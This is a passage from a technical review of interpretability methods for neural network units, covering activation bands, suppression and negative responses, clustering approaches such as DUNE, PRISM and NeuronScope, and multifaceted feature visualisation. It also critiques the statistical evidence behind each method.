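Mu and Andreas had judged 31% of units to be polysemantic from their labels at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected the labels of 128 units by hand and counted a unit as polysemantic unless its labels in all five bands were related. By this standard, about 85% were polysemantic. Unit 368, for instance, had labels for a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different bands.

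La Rosa and colleagues warn that the evaluation is subjective and that the numbers are only an indication. One person might consider a windmill and an amusement park related because both stand outdoors and have large turning parts, while another might not. The two percentages also come from different raters, so the gap between them may partly reflect how strict the raters were.

Adding bands can also raise the count by itself. One unrelated label in any band makes a unit polysemantic, so adding a band to the existing ones can never lower the count. If each band independently had a 31% chance of looking polysemantic, the share of units with at least one such band out of five would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. The close match with 85% is partly luck, because labels in neighbouring bands aren't independent and the raters also compared labels between bands. But the calculation shows that the figure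 could be this high even if the lower bands were no more mixed than the top one.

With ten independent bands, the same calculation gives 98%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a band that repeats its neighbour's label adds nothing to the count. When La Rosa and colleagues tried 10 and 15 bands, fewer than about 30% of the labels were new, and many appeared in several bands.

Default labels, which appear in the lowest band of 93% of ResNet18 units, create another difficulty. If the raters had always treated a default label such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey" as unrelated to a concept like "street", they should have rated at least 93% of units polysemantic. They evidently didn't, but the paper doesn't give a rule for when to treat default labels as separate concepts.

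A fairer comparison would keep the number of labels the same. Researchers could split the top 0.5% into five narrow bands, label each one, and have the same raters blindly judge these sets of five labels and those from the full range. Any remaining difference would come from the lower activations. Until someone does this, the 85% is good evidence that labels often change along the range, but it doesn't reliably show how many units have unrelated meanings.

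### Checking a label below the top

Sampling weaker activations can also test a label that came from the strongest ones. Oikarinen and Weng did this for CLIP-Dissect, using the most interpretable units of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. They compared each unit's label with images drawn at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of its activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the wider samples were only slightly related to the unit's label. Labels for simple properties such as colours held up better than labels for objects.

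This result doesn't necessarily mean the units have further response modes. The ImageNet validation set has only 50 images of each class, so a perfect detector of one class would rank all of them in its top 0.1%, and the other 98% of its top 5% would be images of other classes. Oikarinen and Weng give a similar explanation, that their images include few examples of each complex concept. Because ranks don't show the size of an activation, such a check should also report the activation at each cutoff.

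A test with a known answer gives clearer evidence that the middle of the range can contain something the strongest activations don't show. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to tell white squares, ovals and hearts apart on a black background. They chose the training images so that squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In one version, position predicted the shape for about 60% of the images. The network still did well on test images without this link, so its accuracy did not reveal that it had learned to use position.

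The six images that most strongly activated the output unit for "square" were all large squares, and they were not concentrated on the left. O'Mahony and colleagues then drew six images at random from around the point where the unit's output changes sign. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. A non-square shape on the left could therefore activate the unit about as much as a square elsewhere.

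Six images are a small sample. If position had no effect and a third of all shapes were on the left, three non-squares would all be on the left about one time in 27. But the similarity between the network's internal responses to different images also showed some trace of position. O'Mahony and colleagues also found the same pattern in the middle of the range when they trained networks with a stronger bias.

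## Reading weak, zero and negative responses

The same low activation can have several causes. The input may contain nothing that affects the unit. It may contain a feature that overlaps slightly with what the unit represents, as happens in superposition. Or it may contain a feature that suppresses the unit. Suppression is a second response mode, and a list of top examples can't show it.

Suppose a unit adds 2 for every upward curve, subtracts 3 for every downward curve, and subtracts 0.2 for fur because of an overlap with a fur feature. A blank wall gives 0, a furry rug −0.2 and one downward curve −3. Because fur consistently lowers the activation a little, a labeller who looks at images with slightly negative activations could find a lot of fur and mistake interference for a response mode. Only an intervention can show whether the rest of the network uses such a small difference. An activation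 of 0 can also come from two strong effects that cancel, as when three upward curves and two downward ones give 6 − 6 = 0.

### What different units keep below zero

After a ReLU, the wall, the rug and the downward curve all give 0. Most outputs of InceptionV1's curve detector are also 0. To see what produces these zeros, one can label the inputs with the most negative sums before the ReLU as carefully as those with the most positive. The next layer receives 0 whether the sum was slightly or strongly negative, so suppression in a ReLU unit matters only when it cancels positive input. Adding the suspected suppressor to an input that activates the unit tests this directly. In the example, an upward curve alone gives 2, and adding a downward curve brings the output to 0.

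GELU outputs small negative values for negative sums, and so does Swish, or SiLU, a similar function used in many newer language models. Swish multiplies the sum x by 1/(1 + e^−x). Its lowest output is −0.28, at a sum of about −1.28, and a sum of −6 gives only −0.015. These small values can still matter in a *gated* unit, which multiplies its Swish output by a second weighted sum of the same inputs. If the second sum is 10, then −0.28 becomes −2.8. A positive activation can come from two positive factors or from two negative ones, and the inputs behind the two cases may have nothing in common, so the four combinations of signs are worth sampling separately.

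*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a language model unit, number 9634 in layer 31, that normally weakens the direction it detects, which corresponds to the word "again". In some contexts where that direction is only weakly present, the Swish value is negative and the unit strengthens the direction instead. Earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues treated GELU as essentially a ReLU. One example isn't enough to refute that as a general approximation, but *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that zeroing only the negative sums of a small set of units sharply reduced language models' scores on grammar tests.

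A linear unit, such as a position along a direction in a layer, keeps its negative values. Its most negative band is worth labelling in the same way as its top band, especially because La Rosa and colleagues found most default labels near zero and few at the negative end. Brain cells can't fire at a negative rate, but a cell that fires ten times a second at rest can show suppression by firing less. In a cell that is almost silent at rest, suppression shows up only as a weaker response to something that normally excites it.

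### A test for suppression

A low response counts as suppression only if it falls reliably below the response to a neutral input. The usual neutral input is a plain grey screen for a visual neuron, and a grey image can work for an image classifier. Language models have no obvious equivalent, but a unit's median activation on ordinary text is a reasonable substitute.

It is hard to show that a response is reliably below baseline when the baseline is low. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second at rest, and we count its spikes for 100 milliseconds on each of 30 presentations of an image. If the image has no effect, we expect 30 spikes in total. If spikes occur independently, we would count 15 or fewer by chance about one time in 500. For a neuron that fires once a second, we expect only 3 spikes, and we would count none 5% of the time even if the image had no effect, so complete silence is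 weak evidence of suppression.

Picking the lowest response after the fact makes this worse. If we show the quieter neuron 75 images that have no effect on it, there is a 98% chance that it will be silent for at least one of them. We therefore have to choose a candidate suppressor using one set of responses and test it on another.

### Searching for the least activating images

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) looked for suppression in macaque monkeys and mice. A neuron has *dual-feature selectivity* if its baseline activity is well above zero, one visual feature excites it, and a distinct feature suppresses it. In the monkeys, they recorded from V1 (the first visual area of the cortex) and V4 (a middle stage). In the mice, they recorded from V1 and two neighbouring areas.

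The monkeys looked at thousands of images for 120 milliseconds each. Karantzas and colleagues trained digital twins on the responses and kept the neurons whose predicted responses to unseen images correlated above 0.4 with the recorded averages. That left 443 of 453 neurons in V1 but only 205 of 394 in V4. They then ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins to find each neuron's *most activating images* and *least activating images*.

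The photographs had to be matched for contrast before they were ranked. Doubling a pattern's contrast doubles its effect on a linear unit, so a ranking of unmatched images partly sorts them by contrast. A foggy sky differs little from a grey screen, so it will produce a response near the baseline whatever the neuron detects. If most patterns excite the neuron, foggy skies would fill the bottom of the list and look like a coherent second mode.

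Karantzas and colleagues masked each image to the region that affects the neurons and scaled it to a fixed norm, the square root of the summed squared pixel values. This helps, but images with the same norm aren't necessarily equally strong for a nonlinear neuron. For example, a hundred pixels that each differ from grey by 1 have the same norm as a single pixel that differs by 10. After a reviewer of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* raised this problem, the authors acknowledged that contrast could still have some effect, particularly at the suppressive end.

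They also synthesised least activating images by running activation maximization in reverse, lowering h(x) while keeping the image's norm at ρ. The same search works on an artificial unit, but if the unit has a ReLU, the search should minimise the sum before the ReLU, because the gradient vanishes once the output reaches 0.

For a linear unit with h(x) = w·x, the most and least activating inputs of norm ρ are ρw/‖w‖ and −ρw/‖w‖. If pixel values are measured from grey, the least activating image is the photographic negative of the most activating one and adds no information. Simulated *simple cells*, a standard model of V1 neurons, behaved much like this. Their least activating images had the same stripes in shifted positions. Simulated *complex cells*, which respond to stripes regardless of their exact position, had no coherent least activating images.

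### What suppresses a visual neuron

Real V1 neurons matched neither simulation. Their least activating images differed from the most activating ones in orientation, stripe width and texture as well as position. In V4, the least activating images contained particular contours, colours and textures, with no consistent relation to those in the most activating images. Physiologists had long known that stripes at right angles to a V1 neuron's preferred orientation weaken its response to stripes at that orientation, and the reviewer pointed to work by Tamura and colleagues on suppression by complex objects. The systematic search of both ends of the response range over a very large set of natural images is new.

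The check in the animal used photographs the twins had not been trained on. For each neuron, Karantzas and colleagues took the test image with the lowest predicted response and found where it ranked among the recorded responses. In neurons with a high baseline, this image usually ranked low and produced a response below the baseline, but in neurons that were nearly silent at rest, it could rank anywhere.

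This comes close to the suppression test, because the twin picked the image before anyone looked at the recorded response. The baseline is less satisfactory, because it came from a grey screen shown before each run of 15 images, while the responses came from images shown without a break. Part of a drop could therefore be an after-effect of the previous image. However, neurons with a high baseline had median responses close to that baseline, which is evidence against a general drop during the run. No one has tested the synthesised images in an animal. A second set of twins also predicted extreme responses to them, but these twins were trained on the same recordings and could share some of the errors.

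The number of two-sided neurons is less clear. Karantzas and colleagues analysed the low end only in neurons whose responses had a skew below 2, a cutoff they chose for convenience. 315 of the 443 V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the 205 V4 neurons (82%) met it. Low skew shows that a few strong responses don't dominate the distribution, but it doesn't show suppression.

A stricter count includes only neurons whose least activating images resemble one another more than random images do. In V1, 281 neurons met this standard, or 63% of those with a good twin. In V4, all 168 neurons with a good twin met it, but they make up only 43% of the neurons recorded there. A firm figure would require running the suppression test on each neuron separately.

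Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, found two-tailed response distributions in the visual cortex of primates too. According to Karantzas and colleagues, their V4 recordings also showed no systematic relation between the features at the two ends.

### What a second feature adds to the code

A neuron with two features can tell us more about the image. The information a response r carries about a stimulus x is

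I(x; r) = H(r) − H(r | x),

where H(r) measures how varied the responses are and H(r | x) how much they vary when the stimulus stays the same. Suppose a noiseless neuron responds strongly to 5% of images and stays at its baseline for the rest. Its response carries 0.29 bits per image. If another 5% of images suppress it, the figure rises to 0.57 bits, almost exactly double. The gain shrinks if responses are noisy or the suppressing feature is very rare, and a high baseline costs energy. Karantzas and colleagues present the benefit as a hypothesis and didn't measure it.

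They did test whether an image's similarity to a V4 neuron's most and least activating images helps predict the neuron's response to it. A linear fit to these two similarities explained 23% of the variation in the twin's predictions for neurons with low skew, compared with 4% when random images replaced both reference images. Replacing only the least activating image also made the fit worse, so similarity to that image helps with prediction, but over three quarters of the variation remains unexplained.

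### Putting both ends into words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used twins of the same monkey neurons to describe both ends automatically. For each neuron, they screened the 1.2 million photographs and took the 15 most activating, plus the 15 least activating if the skew was below 2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that can process images, wrote a detailed caption for each photograph and then summarised what the captions at each end had in common. An image generator drew new pictures from each summary. The researchers rotated, scaled and shifted these pictures to find the most extreme predicted response, then did the same with random photographs for comparison.

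At the high end, 96% of neurons in both areas had at least one new picture that scored above 95% of natural images. Results at the low end were very different in the two areas.

| Share of neurons with a picture in the lowest part of the range | V4, from description | V4, random photographs | V1, from description | V1, random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% of responses | 99.4% | 45.2% | 59.5% | 43.8% |
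| Lowest 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| Lowest 1% | 78.9% | 0.0% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

In V1, the descriptions tended either to work very well or to fail. Almost half of the neurons had a picture in the lowest 1%, while about 40% had none even in the lowest 10%. Lad and colleagues suggest that words may be too imprecise to specify exact orientations and stripe widths, or that too many different patterns suppress a V1 neuron for one description to cover.

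These scores show that a description fits the images at a neuron's low end, but not that those images suppress the neuron. Every neuron has a lowest 5% of natural images, whether or not they push it below its baseline. Lad and colleagues also tested the new pictures only on the twins. The twins, the captioning model and the image generator all learned from images much like ImageNet's, so agreement among them may partly reflect their similar training data.

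### Two-sided latents and false gaps

In language models, some units have two sides that both produce high activations. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders whose units, or *latents*, multiply two weighted sums:

f(x) = (l·x)(r·x).

Here x is the vector of activations in one layer of the language model, and l and r are vectors that the autoencoder learns. In the simplest case, l and r are equal and f(x) = (l·x)². Inputs with l·x = 3 and l·x = −3 both give 9, so a list of top examples mixes them. Plotting l·x instead of f(x) separates them.

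One of the first four latents that Dooms and Gauderis plotted had words such as "world", "global" and "international" on one side and "believe", "think" and "feel" on the other. They suspect that the two groups share a region of the layer's activation space but have no deeper connection in meaning. The suppression test doesn't apply here because the groups are two sides of a direction, not the high and low ends of the activation.

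They also warn that plotting only the top activating samples can create an illusory gap, because it leaves out a long tail of weak activations. Suppose l·x follows a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest quarter of the activations (l·x)² then comes from inputs with l·x below −1.15 or above 1.15. A plot of that quarter shows two groups with nothing between them, although three quarters of the inputs lie in the gap. Dooms and Gauderis plotted the same fraction, the top 64,000 of 256,000 inputs, when they searched for curved structures.

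Adding a random sample of the weaker activations fills a false gap. But a filled gap doesn't prove that the groups form a continuum, because text unrelated to either group also lands near zero. Someone has to read the examples in between and check whether they change gradually from one group to the other.

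## Clustering the inputs that activate a unit

Activation bands separate skiing scenes from dog-like animals only if the two produce activations of different strength. Clustering groups inputs by their content instead, so it can also separate response modes of equal strength. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs that activate the unit.
2. Represent each input as a vector, so that similar inputs lie close together.
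3. Run a clustering algorithm on the vectors.
4. Look at examples from each cluster, or have a language model label them.

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), by O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, is an early example. They used k-means to cluster the images that most strongly activated each unit, and removed outliers. Unit 35 in their network had separate clusters for apples and sports. A unit that responded to underwater scenes had one cluster for general scenes, such as coral, and another for scuba divers. Unit 16 had only one cluster. O'Mahony and colleagues also calculated a direction in the layer's activation space for each cluster, and the two directions from unit 35 each responded cleanly to one of its two subjects.

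### Which inputs count as similar

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues represented each image by the network's own activations. Many later methods instead use an outside encoder, a separate model that turns images or texts into vectors. Such an encoder may separate inputs that activate the unit for the same reason. For example, an encoder trained to recognise objects would probably place the spoon that activated InceptionV1's fur unit far from the dogs. The clusters would then suggest a second mode, although the unit detects only one texture.

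The network's own activations have a different drawback, because they also represent everything in the picture that the unit ignores. DUNE, the method by Bağcı and colleagues, avoids this by clustering *contributions*, the products of activation and weight that Cammarata and colleagues also calculated for the curve detector:

c = (w₁q₁, w₂q₂, …),

where q₁, q₂ and so on are the previous layer's activations and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights. Apart from a constant, these contributions add up to the unit's value before the nonlinearity.

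Suppose four units in the previous layer respond to fur, strings, water and grass, with weights of 2, 1, 4 and 0. A dog on grass might produce activations of (3, 0, 0, 5), and a dog indoors (3, 0, 0, 0). Both have contributions of (6, 0, 0, 0), so the grass no longer separates them. A violin with activations of (0, 6, 0, 0) also gives the unit a total of 6, but its contribution vector is at right angles to the dogs'. PURE, an earlier method, also assumes that different concepts activate a unit through different connections.

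DUNE scales every contribution vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and then applies HDBSCAN, which groups densely packed vectors into clusters and leaves stray vectors unassigned. DUNE then splits the unit into one *subunit* per cluster. In the example, the dog subunit would keep the weight from fur and the violin subunit the weight from strings. If no cluster clearly dominates a connection, all subunits share its weight equally. The subunits' weights add up to the original ones, so the subunits' outputs sum exactly to the original value and the network behaves as before.

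Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on DINOv2 with three measures:

- **Similarity of the top images.** They took the 100 images with the highest activations for each unit and compared them in DINOv2's own representation. The score rose from 36 for the original units to 65 for the subunits, on a scale where 100 means identical. The best of the other methods reached 57.
- **Prediction from one concept.** They chose one concept per unit and used its presence to predict the unit's activation on new images. The average correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.34, compared with 0.33 for the best alternative, a sparse autoencoder.
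- **Judgement by other models.** Three models that process images and text chose the more coherent of two sets of top images. DUNE won 67% of its comparisons. Semi-NMF, a factorisation method that doesn't preserve the network's outputs, won 78%.

When Bağcı and colleagues divided each unit's weights at random instead, the parts scored substantially worse on all three measures. This suggests that the contributions carry information about the modes, and that the parts don't look more coherent just because they are smaller and more numerous.

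Clustering DINOv2's raw activations gave an even higher similarity score than DUNE but was much worse at predicting activations. The high score is expected because the similarity measure uses the same representation that produced the clusters. A fair test of a clustering needs a different representation or, better, new inputs.

### PRISM: clustering text

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies the procedure to language models. PRISM works as follows:

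1. **Sample.** Run excerpts of 512 tokens through the model and average the unit's activation over each excerpt. Take one excerpt at every step of 0.001 percentage points between the 99th and 100th percentiles, which gives 1,000 excerpts.
2. **Embed.** Turn each excerpt into a vector with a sentence encoder, a model that places texts of similar meaning close together.
3. **Cluster.** Divide the vectors into five groups with k-means.
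4. **Label.** Give Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, the 20 excerpts with the highest average activations in each cluster. Mark the tokens where the unit is most active, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.

Earlier work had labelled unit 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM produced several descriptions for it, including quantities, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

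As with images, averaging can hide a strong local response, because a single token with an activation of 10 adds only about 0.02 to the average over 512 tokens. The sample for a unit that responds strongly to one rare word could therefore contain few instances of that word.

The sentence encoder represents the whole excerpt, not just the tokens that activate the unit, so k-means might put recipes and football reports in different clusters even if the unit responds to the word "again" in both. The marked tokens may help Gemini identify the shared trigger. PRISM also measures how similar the five descriptions are to one another, and high similarity suggests the unit has only one meaning.

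To score a description, the study has Gemini write ten texts that match it. The score is the chance that one of these texts activates the unit more than a random control text, so 0.5 means the description is no better than guessing. The study scored about 60 units per model and compared PRISM with two methods that write one description per unit: GPT-Explain for GPT-2 XL and Output-Centric for the other models.

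| | GPT-2 XL, units | Llama 3.1 8B, units | GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder | Gemma 2, sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of PRISM's five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average of the five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Single description from the other method | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

PRISM's advantage appears only in the top row, where it has five attempts and GPT-Explain has one. When the paper's control gave each GPT-2 XL unit descriptions that belonged to other units, the best of the five still scored 0.65 on average, about the same as GPT-Explain's single description. The real score of 0.85 is well above that, so at least one of PRISM's descriptions usually fits a GPT-2 XL unit well. The control covered only GPT-2 XL, so it is unclear how much of the 0.71 for Llama comes from having five attempts.

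On GPT-2 XL, PRISM can produce five descriptions that are, on average, about as good as one from GPT-Explain. The averages don't show that PRISM's individual descriptions are better than those of earlier methods. Having five descriptions is useful if they describe different response modes, but some may describe groups that k-means created only because it had to find five.

### NeuronScope: clustering explanations

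*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters statements about a unit instead of the inputs themselves. GPT-4o, a language model, reads the texts that activate the unit most strongly and writes broad explanations of what they share. It then splits these explanations into single conditions, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". An encoder turns the conditions into vectors, HDBSCAN groups the vectors, and the condition nearest the centre of each cluster becomes one of the unit's explanations.

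GPT-4o then tries to improve each explanation in up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round. Another language model uses each candidate to predict the unit's activations on held-out text, and the method selects the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

The study covered three models, with four layers per model and 200 units per layer. Refinement raised the average correlation in every layer, by 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51. Part of the gain may come from choosing the best of up to 40 candidates with the same kind of score that the study reports. The study also compared NeuronScope's scores only with those of NeuronScope without refinement. Liu and colleagues show descriptions from an existing single-description method beside their own but don't report scores for the existing method's descriptions, so the results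 don't establish that several explanations predict a unit better than one.

Units averaged 4.5 to 5.5 explanations each in Llama but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The difference could come from the models themselves or from how GPT-4o words and splits its explanations.

In a worked example from the paper, the clustering dropped one possible mode and listed another several times. GPT-4o wrote three explanations for unit 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, one of them about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute". Splitting the explanations produced two conditions about calculation, but none of the six final explanations mentions calculation. Three of the six concern code comments or the "#" symbol that marks them. Clustering the original texts would have shown how many of them involved calculation.

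### Finding groups where there are none

K-means always returns the number of clusters it is set to find. If we run it on numbers from a single bell curve and set it to find two clusters, it cuts the curve at the mean. The two halves account for 64% of the variance, which could look impressive even though the data have no groups. Two real groups centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, would give about 90%. To tell whether a percentage is high, we have to compare it with the percentage from data that have no groups, which statisticians call a *null comparison*.

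Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, built such comparisons into a score for image classifiers. For each channel of ResNet-50, they collected the 50 image patches with the highest activations and turned them into vectors with CLIP. They ran k-means for two, three, four and five clusters and kept the number with the highest average *silhouette*. For a single patch, the silhouette is

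s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other patches in its own cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A patch with a = 1 and b = 4 has a silhouette of 0.75. If the two distances are equal, the silhouette is 0.

The index combines three scores. S is the average silhouette. Q measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images. D measures how clearly each cluster matches a single text description, using the gap between its best and second-best matches among 1,602 phrases. For each score, Gupta and Kumar generate 20 null values and calculate z, the number of standard deviations by which the real score exceeds their average. They convert z to 1/(1 + e^−z), which is 0.5 at chance level, and multiply the three results. A channel at chance on all three scores gets 0.125, and the maximum is 1.

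The design is sensible, but the null comparison for S can't work as the paper describes it. It rotates all 50 vectors together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The silhouette depends only on these distances, so the null values should equal the real score, apart from small differences caused by where k-means starts, and S should be no better than chance at separating any real channel from null data. Yet the paper reports that S separates them perfectly in the last block, so the code may use a different comparison from the one in the text. Until this is resolved, the index's near-perfect overall separation (0.987, where 0.5 is chance) is weak evidence that the clusters are real.

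The comparison for Q checks whether the real cluster assignments match the class labels better than shuffled ones do. Clusters formed from 50 random photographs would probably pass this test too, because CLIP places pictures of the same class close together.

A better null for S would draw 50 points from a single Gaussian distribution with the same centre and spread as the real vectors, cluster them the same way, and repeat this many times. A second comparison should use 50 random patches from the dataset to show how much grouping comes from the dataset alone. Even a unit that responds to nothing in particular will have both animals and vehicles among its top images. PRISM's paper includes a check with random texts, but it shuffles them between clusters before labelling, so it tests whether Gemini invents themes for unrelated texts, not whether the five clusters exist.

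Channel 1680 is Gupta and Kumar's main example of a unit with two modes. One cluster contains column-like structures and the other foliage and textured backgrounds. The larger cluster holds 27 patches (about 54%) and the smaller one 22 or 23 (the paper gives both 44% and 46%). The patches in the two clusters look different, but the nearly even split is not evidence of two groups, because k-means also splits a single round cloud roughly in half. Channel 1721, which responds consistently to dog faces, has a lower index than channel 1680.

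For ten channels with a high index, Gupta and Kumar also replaced the most activating patch in an image and measured how the channel's activation changed. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, but one from the channel's other cluster lowered it. This is odd, because both patches are among the channel's 50 strongest and should activate it about equally. Perhaps a foliage patch no longer activates the channel when it is placed in a different image. The result suggests that the clusters differ in a way that affects the channel's activation, but it doesn't show that each cluster's content activates the channel by itself.

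### How many clusters

Most of the high-index channels in the last block of ResNet-50 had two or three clusters, and very few had four or five. These counts are the best available hint about the typical number of strong modes in that network, but the search began at two clusters, so it could not find channels with only one. Rare modes are also hard to detect in a sample of fifty patches, because a mode that makes up 4% of the sample would have only two patches.

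The ranking of channels also changes with the size of the sample. The rankings from 40 and 50 patches per channel had a correlation of only 0.42, even though the 50 include all of the 40. Gupta and Kumar call the ranking robust, but ten extra patches can change whether a channel looks clearly divided.

HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters, but the researcher first sets the smallest group that counts as a cluster. For DUNE, this minimum was normally 1,000 image tokens, the small regions into which DINOv2 divides a picture. To make comparisons with other methods fair, Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the minimum or the number of tokens so that DUNE produced about as many parts as those methods, usually eight per original unit. The number of parts is therefore partly the researchers' choice. In one setting with about four parts per unit, DUNE split 673 of DINOv2's 768 units. In a small language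 model, it split three example units into 19 to 24 parts each.

The minimum of 1,000 tokens can also hide modes. Bağcı and colleagues sampled two random tokens from each image in ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 images per class, so each class contributed about 2,600 tokens. If the object fills a third of each picture, fewer than 900 of those tokens fall on it, so a mode that covers just one class might not reach the minimum.

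Since no setting is clearly right, it makes sense to repeat the clustering with several settings and on random halves of the data. We can be more confident in modes that appear in every run than in the number of modes found in a single run.

### Modes below the sample

No clustering algorithm can recover a mode whose inputs are missing from the sample. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their 50 most strongly activating patches may miss modes that occur at moderate activations.

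PRISM's grid reaches only the top 1% of excerpts, whereas DUNE uses the 400,000 strongest tokens, about 16% of the 2.6 million it samples from ImageNet.

To see the effect of these differences, suppose the earlier worked example has a third kind of input. Of the million inputs, 1,000 are still of kind A, centred on 10, and 20,000 of kind B, centred on 6. Another 20,000 are now of kind C, centred on 3.

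| Sample | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 strongest inputs | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 inputs spread over the top 1% | about 100 | about 900 | about 2 | 0 |
| The top 16%, or 160,000 inputs | 1,000 | 20,000 | about 19,000 | about 120,000 |

PRISM's sampling would find kind B, which is absent from the 50 strongest inputs, but it would include only two examples of kind C, too few to form a cluster. The deepest sample contains nearly all of kind C, but the unit hardly responds to three quarters of the inputs in it. An algorithm that can leave inputs unclustered, such as HDBSCAN, suits such a sample better than k-means.

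*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* also tested weaker activations by drawing excerpts from each quarter of GPT-2 XL's activations. Descriptions scored an average of 0.65 for the top quarter, the same as for the top 1%, and 0.53 to 0.56 for the other three quarters. The paper concludes that stronger activations lead to better descriptions.

But a description scores well when texts written from it activate the unit strongly, so an accurate description of weakly activating texts should score badly. If texts written from a bottom-quarter description activated the unit as weakly as the excerpts it was based on, they would activate it more strongly than a random text only about 13% of the time. The actual score of 0.53 suggests that the descriptions missed whatever kept those activations low. One likely reason is that Gemini still received the most activating excerpts in each cluster, with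 their most active tokens marked. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the lower quarters contain modes of their own.

A more direct approach is to draw the same number of inputs from each activation band, including the weak and negative ones, and cluster them all together. The share of each cluster that comes from each band then shows where its inputs lie in the activation range. A cluster that is equally common in every band probably reflects the dataset, while one concentrated in a middle band may be a mode that the top examples miss.

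## Synthesising a separate image for each response mode

The photographs in a cluster share more than the thing that activates the unit. Pictures of grocery shelves may all contain price tags and strip lights, and the cluster doesn't show which of these the unit responds to. A synthesised image can help, because the optimisation mostly adds content that raises the activation. But each run of activation maximisation produces only one image, and it takes several images to show several response modes.

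### Why one run gives one image or a blend

The objective is still h(x) − R(x), the unit's activation minus a penalty for unnatural images, and neither term determines which mode the image will show. At each step, the gradient gives only the effect of small changes to the current image, so the result depends on which mode the image already resembles and how steeply the activation rises towards each mode.

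Blends arise when parts of the image develop separately. Suppose a bell-pepper unit adds up evidence from ten patches of the image, and red and green pepper skin count equally. The gradient in one patch then doesn't depend on what the other nine contain. If the search starts from noise and each patch has an even chance of turning red or green, all ten end up the same colour only about one time in 500. The penalty R does little to prevent this, because a smooth border between red and green skin adds almost nothing to R.

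If red skin raised the activation twice as steeply as green skin did, most patches would probably turn red. The image would then look like an ordinary picture of red peppers and would not show that the unit also responds to green ones.

### Starting from an average of similar images

Nguyen and colleagues left the objective alone and changed the starting image. For an output unit of CaffeNet, their method works as follows:

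1. **Record the layer codes.** Run the roughly 1,300 training images of the unit's class through the network. For each image, record the activations of all 4,096 units in the layer just before the output.
2. **Shorten the codes.** Reduce each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
3. **Draw a map.** Use t-SNE, an algorithm that places images with similar codes close together, to give each image a position on a flat map.
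4. **Cluster the map.** Divide it into ten clusters with k-means.
5. **Average.** In each cluster, take the 15 images nearest the centre and average them pixel by pixel.
6. **Optimise.** Run activation maximization once per cluster, starting from its average instead of random pixels.

The average of 15 photographs is blurry. If their details were unrelated, averaging would reduce the contrast of those details to about a quarter, since 1/√15 is 0.26. Features the photographs share, such as blue at the top and green at the bottom, remain. Nguyen and colleagues also tried single images and averages of 50, 100 and 200, and found that 15 worked best.

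Two regularisers keep the image looking natural during the last step. After every change that raises the activation, a smoothing procedure searches for a similar image with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels. The network also receives a randomly placed window of a slightly larger canvas each time, so a pattern has to raise the activation in several positions. In the paper's tests, smoothing alone worked about as well as the two together.

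For the bell-pepper unit, the ten images included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. The images for the movie-theater unit showed rows of seats facing a stage, and also the outside of the building by day and by night. For the grocery-store unit, the method generated separate images of the produce, the cashier and the shopfront.

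The network classified two of the grocery-store images as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. Many real photographs in this class show little except rows of fruit, so the images are a reasonable picture of one facet. The classifications also show that the unit doesn't fully determine the result. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a search with no penalty would almost certainly have made "grocery store" the top class.

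A hidden unit has no class to take images from, so Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 images that activated the unit most among the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set (the top 2%). For units in convolutional layers, they used patches the size of the unit's *receptive field*, the region of the image that can affect it. They took the codes from the unit's own layer. They tried smaller samples, from the top 0.05% to the top 0.3%, and saw no improvement.

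### How much the starting image decides

Ten starting images can produce ten different results even for a unit with only one mode. For example, the linear unit h(x) = w·x has only one preferred pattern, w. Any starting image is the sum of a multiple of w and a remainder u at right angles to w. Each step up the gradient adds more of w and leaves u unchanged. The final images will therefore differ in u, although u has no effect on the activation.

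A penalty can remove the remainder, but only slowly. If it shrinks the image by 1% at each step, 37% of u is left after 100 steps and 1% after about 460. Variety among the results is therefore weak evidence of several modes unless we know how much of the starting image remains.

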